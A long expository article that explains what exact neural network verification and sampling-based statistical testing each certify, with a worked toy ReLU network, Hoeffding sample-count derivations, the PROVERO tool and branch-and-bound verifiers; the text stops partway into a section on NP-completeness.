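# Sampling bounds and exact verification of neural networks: what each can certify and at what cost

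## What do exact verification and statistical testing each claim?

Neural network verification is the study of how to establish that a trained network obeys a stated rule. It descends from formal methods, the use of logic and mathematics to prove software correct. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes how the aviation industry already relies on such proofs for flight software, and how far machine learning lagged behind at the time. The other way to gain assurance is to run the network on many inputs and count the failures. Both approaches can produce a mathematical guarantee, and researchers use the words "verified" and "certified" for both, but the guarantees are about different things.

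Here, a neural network is a function that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a list of output numbers (d is the *input dimension*; a grey image has one number per pixel). Each of its layers multiplies the list it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed vector, and applies an activation function to every resulting number. The most important activation function here is the *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it is linear on each side of a single bend at zero. Each ReLU in the network is one neuron. Without these bends, the whole network would be a single affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), which would be much easier to verify.

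A *specification* is a precise rule that fixes which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It usually has a precondition, which marks out a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which constrains the outputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the annual contest between verification programs, where each problem consists of a network, a specification of this form and a time limit. A typical one starts from a single image of a handwritten digit. The input region holds every image whose pixels all lie within a distance r of the original, and the postcondition is that the network still outputs the same digit. (Many papers write ε for this radius. The letter r avoids a clash with the statistical tolerance ε, defined below.)

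When the output is free text, nobody can write the postcondition as an inequality, so a *judge* (a program, a model or a person) decides whether an output breaks the specification. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calls the judge a safety oracle and gives a blacklist of words, a trained classifier and human moderators as examples.

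Testing also needs an *input distribution* D, the probability distribution that supplies the test inputs. Unlike a region, D specifies how often each input occurs as well as which inputs count. The *violation probability* p is the probability that an input drawn from D makes the network break the specification. For language models, the probability can instead be taken over the model's own random choice of words, as Nazeri and colleagues do for a single fixed prompt.

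### The two claims

Side by side, the results look like this:

- Exact verification: for every x in the region, the specification holds.
- Statistical testing: with confidence 1−δ, p is at most some stated number.

Exact verification makes a universal claim, or *worst-case property*, which covers every input in a set and is false if there is a single exception. Statistical testing makes a claim about a rate, which can hold despite exceptions if they are rare under the input distribution D. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) write both claims using a score g(x, f(x)) that is at least zero when the output f(x) is acceptable for x. The universal claim is that g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in the set. The probabilistic claim concerns the probability that g(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 when x is drawn at random from D, which is 1−p, where p is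 the probability of an unacceptable output.

*Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying systems built on language models, gives an example of a rate claim: over a distribution of prompts meant to elicit harm, the response is safe with probability at least 0.99. To check this, a tester draws prompts independently from the distribution, has a judge label each response safe or unsafe, and computes a bound from the counts. The number of independent test inputs is the *sample count* n. If the result is an estimate of p and not only an upper bound, it has a *tolerance* ε, which is how far the estimate may be from p.

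One argument for estimating a violation rate, made by Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, is that worst-case robustness is too strict a requirement. Practical networks are unlikely to have it, verifiers are unlikely to be able to prove it, and real inputs mostly come from non-adversarial distributions. Webb (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, made an argument that seems stronger. When a property is false, a verifier shows only that it is false, whereas an estimate of p also measures how badly it fails. In some applications, though, even rare violations matter. For example, an attacker may search for a violating input, however rarely D would produce it.

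### A network small enough to check by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, so that the input region is a square with area 4. The network is

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5·ReLU(x1 + 3).

The third ReLU receives x1 + 3, which is at least 2 on the square, so it always passes its input through unchanged. The other two receive positive numbers in some parts of the square and negative numbers in others. A ReLU neuron is *unstable* if nobody has proven that its input keeps one sign over the whole region. U denotes the number of unstable neurons, so here U = 2.

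An *activation pattern* is the list of which ReLUs are on (positive input) and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, every ReLU is either the identity or zero, so f is affine. In this network the pattern changes along the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square and divide it into four triangles.

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Part of the square | f on that part | Largest value |
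|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | right | 1.5·x1 − 1.5 | 0 |
| on | off | top | 0.5·x1 + x2 − 1.5 | 0 |
| off | on | bottom | 0.5·x1 − x2 − 1.5 | 0 |
| off | off | left | −0.5·x1 − 1.5 | −1 |

An affine function on a triangle takes its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to find the maximum. The maximum of f over the square is 0, which f reaches along the whole edge x1 = 1.

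The specification "f ≤ 0.1" holds everywhere on the square with some margin, but "f ≤ −0.1" is false, since f(1, 0) = 0. Let D be the uniform distribution on the square, and let p be the probability that a random point violates the second specification. The region where f > −0.1 consists of a strip along the right edge, where x1 > 14/15, and two small triangles that touch the strip near the corners. The strip has area 30/225 and each triangle has area 1/225, for a total of 32/225. Dividing by the square's area of 4 gives p = 8/225, which is about 3.6%, or roughly one point in 28.

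So the property fails even though p is small, and a verifier would return "violated" with a point such as (1, 0). It would return the same verdict for an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), which takes the function f(x) = x, with x within 0.1 of 1, and requires the output to be at least 1. The input 0.99 refutes that property, which fails half the time under a uniform distribution. The two examples illustrate Webb's complaint that the verdict doesn't show how often a property fails.

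A small p also doesn't imply that there are no violations. With a threshold of −0.001 instead of −0.1, the same calculation gives p ≈ 0.00033, about one draw in 3,000, and (1, 0) is still a counterexample. Violations can exist even when p is exactly 0. The specification "f < 0" is false at every point of the right-hand edge, but an edge has no area, so p = 0 under the uniform distribution. A tester could draw points forever and, with probability one, never find a violation. However, a single violating input found by sampling disproves the universal claim with certainty.

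The figure 8/225 also has no confidence level, because it came from geometry, without sampling. Boetius and colleagues built an algorithm that similarly computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on p for actual networks. A claim about a probability can therefore be proven, and δ is needed only when someone estimates the probability from a sample.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proven. Urban and Miné treat soundness as the requirement that every formal method must meet. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it either proves the property or returns an input that violates it.

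Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network's output, is sound and incomplete. It computes the range of each operation's output from the ranges of its inputs. In the toy network, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each of the first two ReLUs outputs something between 0 and 2. The last term subtracts between 1 and 2. Adding up the extremes puts f between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct, but an upper bound of 3 is too loose to prove "f ≤ 0.1", although the property holds. The bound is loose because the method treats the terms as independent when they share their inputs. No single input produces all three extremes, since the first ReLU reaches 2 only at (1, 1), the second reaches 2 only at (1, −1), and the subtracted term is smallest at x1 = −1.

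*Branch and bound* fixes this defect by bounding the output over a region, splitting the region wherever the bound is too loose, and repeating the process on the pieces. Splitting on the signs of the two unstable ReLUs produces the four rows of the table, and the bound is exact on each of them. However, each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces.

Urban and Miné recall Rice's theorem, which implies that no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether the program is correct. A verifier must therefore give up automation, generality or completeness. Verifiers for ReLU networks can be complete because they give up generality and handle only functions made of finitely many affine pieces. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) note in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* that branch and bound gives a complete verifier only when the activation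 functions are piecewise linear. Completeness also depends on having enough time. In the 2026 competition, a verifier that runs out of time on a problem has neither proved nor refuted anything, and scores zero on that problem.

Even a sound proof applies only to a description of the network. Many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point and rounds its results. In the toy example, "f ≤ 0" holds with no margin, so a rounding error could break it on an actual machine; "f ≤ 0.1" would absorb such an error. Ladner and colleagues faced this problem when judging alleged counterexamples. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that satisfied the constraints up to a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct under the rules. In 2026, only a counterexample that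 satisfied the original constraints in a fixed reference implementation could overturn another program's proof. The organisers concede that inputs very close to the boundary may still fall on either side of it, depending on the details of the arithmetic.

### What δ ranges over

A statistical guarantee contains two probabilities, one nested inside the other. The inner probability concerns a new case and the outer one concerns the selection of the sample, a distinction made in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), a paper about proving control systems safe from sampled trajectories. For a network test, the inner probability is p. The outer one is the *error probability* δ, the chance, over the random draw of the n test inputs, that the stated bound on p is wrong. The *confidence* is 1−δ. Notation varies between papers. In *SAVER*, a toolbox for sampling-based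 verification, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) write Δ for the acceptable violation probability and β for the error probability.

Only the sample changes from one test to the next, while the network and p stay fixed. It is therefore a mistake to read "95% confidence" as a 95% chance that this particular network meets the bound, and the toy example shows how large the mistake can be.

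Suppose a tester checks the specification "f ≤ −0.1" by drawing 100 points uniformly from the square, and certifies that p is at most 3% if none of them violates it. If the true p is above 3%, the chance of drawing 100 points without a violation is less than 0.97 to the power 100, or about 4.8%, so the rule's error probability is below 5% for any network. For the toy network, p is 8/225, or about 3.6%, so the certificate would be false. The tester would still issue it with probability (1 − 8/225) to the power 100, or about 2.7%. That is within the 5% that δ permits, even though every certificate the rule issues for this network is false.

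In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) certify that only a small fraction of a selected training set is unsafe. They state that, for their method, δ bounds the probability that a certificate is both issued and wrong. Once a certificate has been issued, the probability that it is wrong can exceed δ, particularly where certificates are rare. Calculating that second probability requires knowing how common bad networks are among those that people test, and the sample contains no information about that.

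Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, insisted that the coverage probability applies to a long run of intervals from valid studies, not to any one of them (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers and statistics teachers, and found that people often misread a confidence interval as a range that contains the true value with the stated probability. The usual wording encourages this mistake. *Lumos*, for example, states in effect that the interval contains p with probability 1−δ, which is correct before the sample is drawn, while the endpoints are still random. After the draw, the endpoints are fixed, and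 p either lies between them or does not.

δ also accounts for only one way of being wrong, an unlucky sample. Greenland and colleagues stress that every such guarantee rests on assumptions about how the data came about. For a network test these are that the n inputs are independent, that they really come from D, and that the judge labels the outputs correctly. A judge that misses half of the violations would lead to a bound on the violations it notices, at the same nominal confidence.

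## Why does the number of samples not depend on input dimension or network size?

For each sample, the tester draws an input from D, runs the network on it and passes the output to the judge. The result is a single bit, which is 1 if the output breaks the specification and 0 if it doesn't. By the definition of p, the bit is 1 with probability p, so the tester's data are equivalent to flips of a biased coin. For the toy network and the specification "f ≤ −0.1", the bias is 8/225. An image classifier with a billion weights could also have a violation probability of 8/225, and its list of bits would then have the same distribution as the toy network's. The input dimension, the number of layers and the weights affect the bits only through p.

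Choosing the number of test inputs is the same problem as choosing how many times to flip a coin to learn its bias. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, a testing tool built on this reduction. It needs only black-box access, meaning the tester can run the network but doesn't have to see its weights.

### Hoeffding's inequality

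Let p̂ be the fraction of violations among n independent test inputs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that p̂ differs from the true violation probability p by ε or more. Hoeffding published it in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, for sums of any bounded independent variables. The proof is short when the variables are all 0 or 1, as they are here.

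It begins with Markov's inequality, which Harvey (2020), in *Machine Learning Theory*, states for any random quantity Y that is never negative: P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y]/a for every a > 0, where E[Y] is the mean of Y. (If Y reached a more often than that, those cases alone would push the mean above E[Y].) Applied directly to the number of violations, this gives a weak bound. The trick is to apply it to an exponential. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the bits and pick any λ > 0. The event p̂ − p ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − p)) ≥ exp(λnε), so Markov's inequality gives

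P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε) · E[exp(λ·Σ(Xᵢ − p))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. The last factor is therefore the n-th power of E[exp(λ(X − p))], the mean for a single flip.

That single-flip mean still contains the unknown p, which has to go. Its logarithm is

L(λ) = −λp + ln(1 − p + p·exp(λ)).

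Both L and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative is q(1 − q), where q = p·exp(λ)/(1 − p + p·exp(λ)) lies between 0 and 1. Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, Taylor's theorem gives L(λ) ≤ λ²/8. This is the coin-flip case of Hoeffding's lemma. *Hoeffding's Inequality and Martingales* (Abernethy and Zhu, 2015) states the lemma for any mean-zero variable confined to an interval, with a bound that depends only on the interval's width. A violation bit lies between 0 and 1 for every network, so the width is always 1.

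Putting the pieces together, P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−λnε + nλ²/8) for every positive λ. The exponent is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals −2nε². The same argument covers errors in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

This is at most δ as soon as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The formula contains neither the input dimension d nor any property of the network. Vidyasagar and Blondel (2001) point out in *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems* that the bound does not depend on the nature of the sampled set, including its dimension.

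### What the formula costs

For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives ln(200)/0.0002 = 26,491.6, which rounds up to 26,492. A tester who draws that many points from the toy square should see about 942 violations of "f ≤ −0.1". With 99% confidence, the observed fraction will be within 0.01 of the true 3.6%. The same number of draws gives the same guarantee for a network of any size.

| Tolerance ε | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.000001 |
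|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 265 | 381 | 726 |
| 0.01 | 26,492 | 38,005 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 2,649,159 | 3,800,452 | 7,254,329 |

Going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence multiplies n by less than three, while one more decimal place of precision multiplies it by 100. Higher confidence needs so few extra samples because the proof bounds the failure probability by an exponential that shrinks with n. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the bits, would require 250,000 samples for ε = δ = 0.01, and ten times as many each time δ shrinks by a factor of ten.

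A small network needs as many samples as a large one for the same guarantee. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues demonstrated their toolbox on a network with four inputs and two layers of ten neurons. With tolerance and error probability both at 0.001, one of their two methods required 3,800,452 samples, the figure in the table. An exact method may well be the better choice for a network that small.

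The formula somewhat overestimates the number of samples needed, because it must hold for every possible p. A fair coin is the hardest to estimate, and a normal approximation gives about 16,600 flips for it at ε = δ = 0.01. The toy network's bias of 8/225 would need only about 2,300, but a tester who doesn't know p can't rely on that smaller number. Sharper inequalities exist, especially for very small p, but according to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), Hoeffding's own results were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

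### Grids, and why random draws escape the dimension

A tester could evaluate the network on a regular grid over the input region instead of at random points. With k points per axis, a grid in d dimensions takes k^d evaluations. In the toy square, 26,492 evaluations are enough for a grid of about 163 by 163. With 15 inputs, they are too few for even two points per axis, which would take 2^15 = 32,768 evaluations. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, and a grid with only two grey levels per pixel has about 10^236 points.

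Random sampling avoids this growth because it estimates a share of the region. Bai, Tempo and Fu explain in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* that when the region grows or gains dimensions, the volume that counts as "1% of it" grows too. However, they conclude that the number of samples needed to get near the worst input generally grows exponentially with the dimension. In a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the points within 0.05 of a given interior point in every coordinate fill 0.1^d of the volume, so a tester would need about 10^d uniform draws to land among them once.

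### What size still affects

The formula gives the number of runs needed, but each run takes longer on a large network. When Baluta and colleagues tested large image classifiers, one sample took about 3 milliseconds on average. They also tested a classifier that adds random noise inside the network and averages 25 noisy results for each answer. That test needed only 20,753 samples per image but took about 1,500 seconds, or 72 milliseconds per sample.

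Drawing from D can also be hard. If D is uniform on a box, d independent random numbers make one input. For other distributions, Vidyasagar and Blondel warn that generating independent samples could be difficult. No generator exists for the images that a car's camera will record next year, so only past recordings are available.

The meaning of p also depends on D. Bai and colleagues show this with two extreme cases for the same network and specification. If D gives no weight to the violating inputs, p is 0, and if it gives no weight to the other inputs, p is 1. The bound holds for either D, so a tester needs a separate argument for why the chosen distribution matters.

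### What the bound assumes

The proof used independence to turn the mean of a product into a product of means. Suppose a tester draws 265 inputs and tests 100 near-copies of each. This produces 26,500 results, but if each copy always gives the same result as its original, the guarantee is the one for n = 265, with a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.01. Consecutive video frames cause a milder version of the same problem. The network also must not carry information from one test to the next, as a chatbot with a persistent memory would. Randomness inside the network doesn't affect the guarantee if it is drawn independently on each run.

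The tester must also fix the specification before looking at the sample. If D is continuous and the tester writes the rule "every input outside my sample counts as a violation" after seeing the sample, the observed violation rate is 0 but the true rate is 1. Adjusting a threshold or rewording the judge's instructions until the sampled outputs pass is a weaker version of the same mistake.

Finally, n must not depend on the results. Each time a tester computes the interval p̂ ± ε and considers stopping, they have another chance to stop on an unlucky sample. If the tester recomputes a 99% interval after every draw, with no limit on the number of draws, then for any p strictly between 0 and 1, some interval will miss p with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far a running average strays from its mean. Repeated checks are fine if the tester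 divides δ among them in advance.

### Many properties at once

The same device of dividing δ lets one sample serve many specifications. The *union bound*, which Harvey gives in the same notes, states that the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. With K specifications, the chance that any of the K estimates is off by ε or more is therefore at most 2K·exp(−2nε²), and the requirement becomes

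n ≥ (ln(2/δ) + ln K) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, testing a thousand specifications takes 61,031 samples in total, and testing a million takes 95,570. The tester runs the network once on each sample and checks the output against all K specifications.

Some infinite families of specifications need no extra samples. The method behind the 3,800,452 samples above uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which has the same formula for n as a single specification but covers the rules "the score is at most t" for all t simultaneously. With 26,492 points from the toy square, a tester could bound the violation rate of "f ≤ t" for every t and choose t after seeing the results. For other infinite families, Vidyasagar and Blondel use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many ways the sets in a family can split a collection of points. If this dimension is finite, a finite sample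 is enough for the whole family, but the number of samples needed grows with the dimension.

The ln K term can also bring network size back into the bound. If someone uses the test inputs to choose among K networks, the bound must hold for all K at once. If training used those inputs, the candidates are all the networks that training could have produced. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln K is about 22 million and n is roughly 110 billion. This is a crude upper limit, but it shows why the test inputs must play no part in training or selecting the network, which keeps K at 1.

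### The forerunners in robust control

Control engineers made this trade of certainty for speed in the 1990s. A controller has to keep a machine stable even though some physical parameters, such as masses or delays, are known only to within a range. One version of the problem is to decide whether a square matrix is stable, that is, whether all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, for every choice of entries within given intervals. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of other problems for which none is known.

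Khargonekar and Tikku (1996), in *Randomized algorithms for robust control analysis and synthesis have polynomial complexity*, showed that engineers need far less computation if they accept a high-confidence conclusion instead of a worst-case guarantee. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derived explicit sample counts for such tests, much smaller than the classical ones. For the matrix problem, Vidyasagar and Blondel describe drawing matrices at random and checking whether each is stable. If one is unstable, the answer is certainly "no". If all the sampled matrices are stable, the answer is "yes", which may be wrong, but the engineer can bound the probability of a "yes" when more than a chosen fraction of the matrices is unstable.

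Bai and colleagues work through an example with four uncertain parameters, in which stability means that all roots of a polynomial have negative real parts. A classical theorem could prove stability only on a box with sides shorter than 0.02. They instead drew 4,603 points from a box with sides of length 1, and every one was stable. With 99% confidence, at most 0.1% of the larger box is unstable, and that box has at least 6,250,000 times the volume of the smaller one. (When no draw fails, a sharper formula than Hoeffding's applies, hence the small count.)

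Their algebra also shows that the larger box is not entirely stable, because the polynomial has a root at exactly zero wherever the first parameter equals 0.01. Those points form a slice with no volume, like the edge x1 = 1 of the toy square, so they don't contradict the statistical result.

### PROVERO

Baluta and colleagues brought this approach to large neural networks with PROVERO, which takes a threshold θ and a margin η and decides whether p is at most θ. It must answer "yes" if p ≤ θ and "no" if p > θ + η, in each case with probability at least 1−δ. If p is between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable.

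The straightforward way to decide is to estimate p to within η/2. Baluta and colleagues calculate that this takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, which is over 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. A 152-layer image classifier that takes 70.9 milliseconds per input would need more than 1,083 hours on a GPU. The number of samples is this high partly because they used a variant of the Chernoff bound. Hoeffding's inequality, with ε = 0.0005, gives about 10.6 million for the same task.

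PROVERO saves samples by first testing wide intervals on both sides of θ. If the result is unclear, it halves the intervals, and it makes the narrow comparison only at the end. At δ = 0.01, its formula gives about 870 samples for telling p ≤ 0.15 apart from p > 0.25, but about 4.6 million for telling p ≤ 0.1 apart from p > 0.101. If θ = 0.1 and the true p is 0.3, showing that p is above 0.25 is enough, so PROVERO can skip the narrow comparison and needs only 4,246 samples. When p is very close to θ, the adaptive method saves no samples. Because PROVERO checks the data repeatedly, it divides δ by the maximum number of checks, which is about 19 for these settings.

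The experiments covered 38 networks. For each test image, D was uniform over the inputs within a distance r of it, and a violation was a change in the predicted label. Thirty-three of the networks classified handwritten digits and had up to 88,500 hidden units (neurons between the input and the output). The other five were standard classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and had 15 million to 49.8 million hidden units. On the digit networks, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average, 687 times fewer than the plain estimate and about 130 times fewer than Hoeffding's count.

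The ImageNet results illustrate this independence from network size. With θ = η = 0.001, VGG16, which has 15 million hidden units, required about 658,000 samples per image, and Inception-v3, which has 32 million, required about 664,000. At 3 milliseconds per sample, both took roughly half an hour per image.

Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with ERAN, which they considered the most scalable verifier of worst-case properties at the time. ERAN is sound but incomplete, so it can be inconclusive. It ran out of time on all five ImageNet classifiers, while PROVERO finished within its limit of 2,000 seconds per image and was inconclusive in fewer than 2% of cases. On the digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the inputs once r exceeded 0.05. PROVERO gave a definite answer in over 95% of the cases where ERAN was inconclusive.

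ERAN, however, had to prove that no input within distance r changes the label, while a "yes" from PROVERO at these settings means, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.11% of those inputs do. The 99% confidence applies to each test separately, so the guarantee would allow about 350 wrong verdicts in the 35,431 tests on the digit networks. By the union bound, 99% confidence that every verdict is correct would take about two and a half times as many samples per test. Wherever ERAN proved robustness, PROVERO also returned "yes", as it should, because p = 0 when no input in the region changes the label.

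## Why does exact verification take exponential time?

A sampling test runs the network and ignores its weights. An exact verifier has to reason about the weights, and the ReLUs make that expensive. The most direct complete method has four steps:

1. Compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the input of every ReLU over the whole region, one layer at a time.
2. Mark each ReLU as stable or unstable. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through everywhere in the region. If u ≤ 0, it always outputs zero. In every other case it is unstable.
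3. List all on/off combinations of the U unstable ReLUs. There are 2^U of them.
4. For each combination, find the largest output among the inputs that produce it.

Step 4 is a *linear program* because it maximises an affine function subject to linear inequalities, which a computer can do in polynomial time. Under a fixed activation pattern, the output is affine, and a ReLU is on exactly when an affine function of x is at least zero. The largest of the 2^U answers is the network's exact maximum.

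For the toy network, the interval bound of 3 was too loose to prove the specification "f ≤ 0.1" on the square. Two of the three ReLUs are unstable, so there are four linear programs, one for each on/off pattern. For the pattern with x1 + x2 on and x1 − x2 off, the program is to maximise 0.5·x1 + x2 − 1.5 subject to x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 and both inputs between −1 and 1. The maximum is 0, at (1, 1). The other three programs have maxima of 0, 0 and −1, as in the earlier table. All four maxima are below 0.1, so the property holds.

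With U = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion patterns, and a computer that solved a thousand linear programs per second would need about 35 years to solve one for every pattern. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, which means at least 2^800 patterns, a number with 241 digits.

### Pruning the search

Branch and bound tries to settle many patterns at once. For this it needs a bound that works while some ReLUs are still undecided. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, describe the usual one. The graph of an unstable ReLU is a bent line, and the verifier replaces it with the smallest triangle that contains it. If z is the ReLU's input and y its output, the triangle is

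y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

All three conditions are linear, so a single linear program covers every pattern. Its maximum is never below the true maximum, but it may be above it because the triangle allows outputs that the ReLU never produces.

In the toy network, both unstable ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the third condition becomes y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the terms gives f ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1. This bound is tighter than the interval bound of 3 but doesn't prove f ≤ 0.1, so the verifier has to split.

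| Subproblem | Upper bound on f | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | 1 | split on the sign of x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | proven |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1 | split on the sign of x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 0 | proven |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | proven |

In the half where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs zero and the bound becomes −0.5·x2 − 0.5, which is at most 0, so the verifier can close this half without deciding the second ReLU. Pruning doesn't save work on a network this small, since the search in the table solves five linear programs and plain enumeration solves only four. But if U is 40 and one side closes after the first split, the verifier skips about 550 billion patterns.

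The amount of searching depends on the specification as well as on U. The first row of the table already proves "f ≤ 1", and a verifier can disprove "f ≤ −0.1" immediately by evaluating the network at (1, 0). The properties that take longest to verify tend to be true ones that hold by a thin margin, because the verifier must keep splitting until its bounds are tighter than the margin.

The order of the splits also affects how long verification takes. Xu and colleagues describe a common heuristic that estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the bound, then splits the one with the highest estimate. A verifier can instead split the input region into boxes, but with many inputs it would need far too many, just as a regular grid needs too many test points.

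Most of the engineering has gone into solving each subproblem faster. Xu and colleagues replaced nearly all the linear programs with *bound propagation*, which puts one straight line above and one below the graph of each unstable ReLU. It then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has an affine function of the input that lies above (or below) the output on the whole region. The calculation that led to 0.5·x1 + 0.5 is an example. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems in parallel. Their verifier ran about 30 times faster than a basic branch and bound with linear programs.

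Xu and colleagues also found that relying on bound propagation alone can make the verifier incomplete. Suppose a network contains both ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). No input can turn the first off and the second on, and a linear program detects this contradiction. Bound propagation can miss it and return a bound for an empty set of inputs. If that bound is too loose and every ReLU is already fixed on or off, the verifier has no ReLU left to split and never reaches an answer. They therefore kept the linear program as a feasibility check and called it only when necessary.

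Zhou and colleagues use each split to tighten the bounds on neurons throughout the network. A condition such as x1 + x2 ≤ 0 removes part of the input region, and the bounds may be tighter over the smaller region. In their example with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, recomputing all the bounds from scratch took about 10 seconds per subproblem. Their method instead shrinks the input box and reuses the affine functions already in memory, which took 0.3 seconds. It cut the number of subproblems by up to 96% and is part of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the 2025 verification competition.

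Gains of this size are small against a full tree of 2^U patterns. A verifier that is 30 times faster, or that has 25 times fewer subproblems to solve, can handle about five more unstable neurons in the same time, because 2^5 = 32. Verifying large networks is feasible only because, on many real problems, most branches close long before the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron.

### The same choice as an integer variable

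A verifier can also hand the whole problem to a general optimisation program. In *mixed-integer linear programming*, the constraints are linear but some variables may take only whole-number values. For each unstable ReLU, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this forces y = z, and y ≥ 0 then gives z ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ 0, which forces y = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is off. The U such variables have 2^U possible settings, one for each on/off pattern.

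Solvers for such programs typically begin by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest y this allows is u·(z − l)/(u − l), which is the top edge of the triangle above. The solver then fixes the variables one after another, so it is also doing branch and bound. The encoding needs finite bounds l and u for every unstable ReLU. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that such bounds are only guaranteed to exist if the specification limits the range of every input.

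### What makes a neuron unstable

For a neuron in the first layer, a short formula gives the exact range of its input. If the neuron computes a₁x₁ + … + a_d·x_d + c and the region is a box with centre x̂ and radius r, the value at the centre can move up or down by at most

r·(|a₁| + … + |a_d|).

The neuron is unstable when this amount is larger than the distance between zero and the neuron's value at the centre. Zhou and colleagues use the same formula for deeper neurons, with an affine bound in place of the neuron's own weights.

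In the toy network, with a box centred at (0.5, 0), the first two ReLUs both have the value 0.5 at the centre, and the absolute values of each one's weights sum to 2. Both are therefore stable for r ≤ 0.25, so U = 0 and a single linear program settles any specification of the form "f ≤ t". Between r = 0.25 and r = 3.5, U = 2, and beyond that the third ReLU is unstable too. For a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an image, with weights of typical size 0.05, the absolute values sum to about 39, so a radius of 0.1 can move the neuron's input by 3.9 in either direction.

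The bounds get looser with depth. A verifier may therefore mark a neuron as unstable even though its input never changes sign, and then has to split it.

A developer can lower U during training by computing l and u for each neuron and adding a penalty whenever they have opposite signs, which moves the bends away from the training examples. But a strong penalty makes the network less flexible near the training data, because the network is affine on the region around an image if every ReLU is stable there.

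### Could a better algorithm avoid the cost?

All the methods so far search through activation patterns. A different kind of algorithm might not need to, but complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no algorithm is fast on every network.

A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if it is also NP-hard. In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz and colleagues claimed that deciding whether some input to a ReLU network violates the specification is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange don't doubt the claim, but they found mistakes in both parts of the proof.

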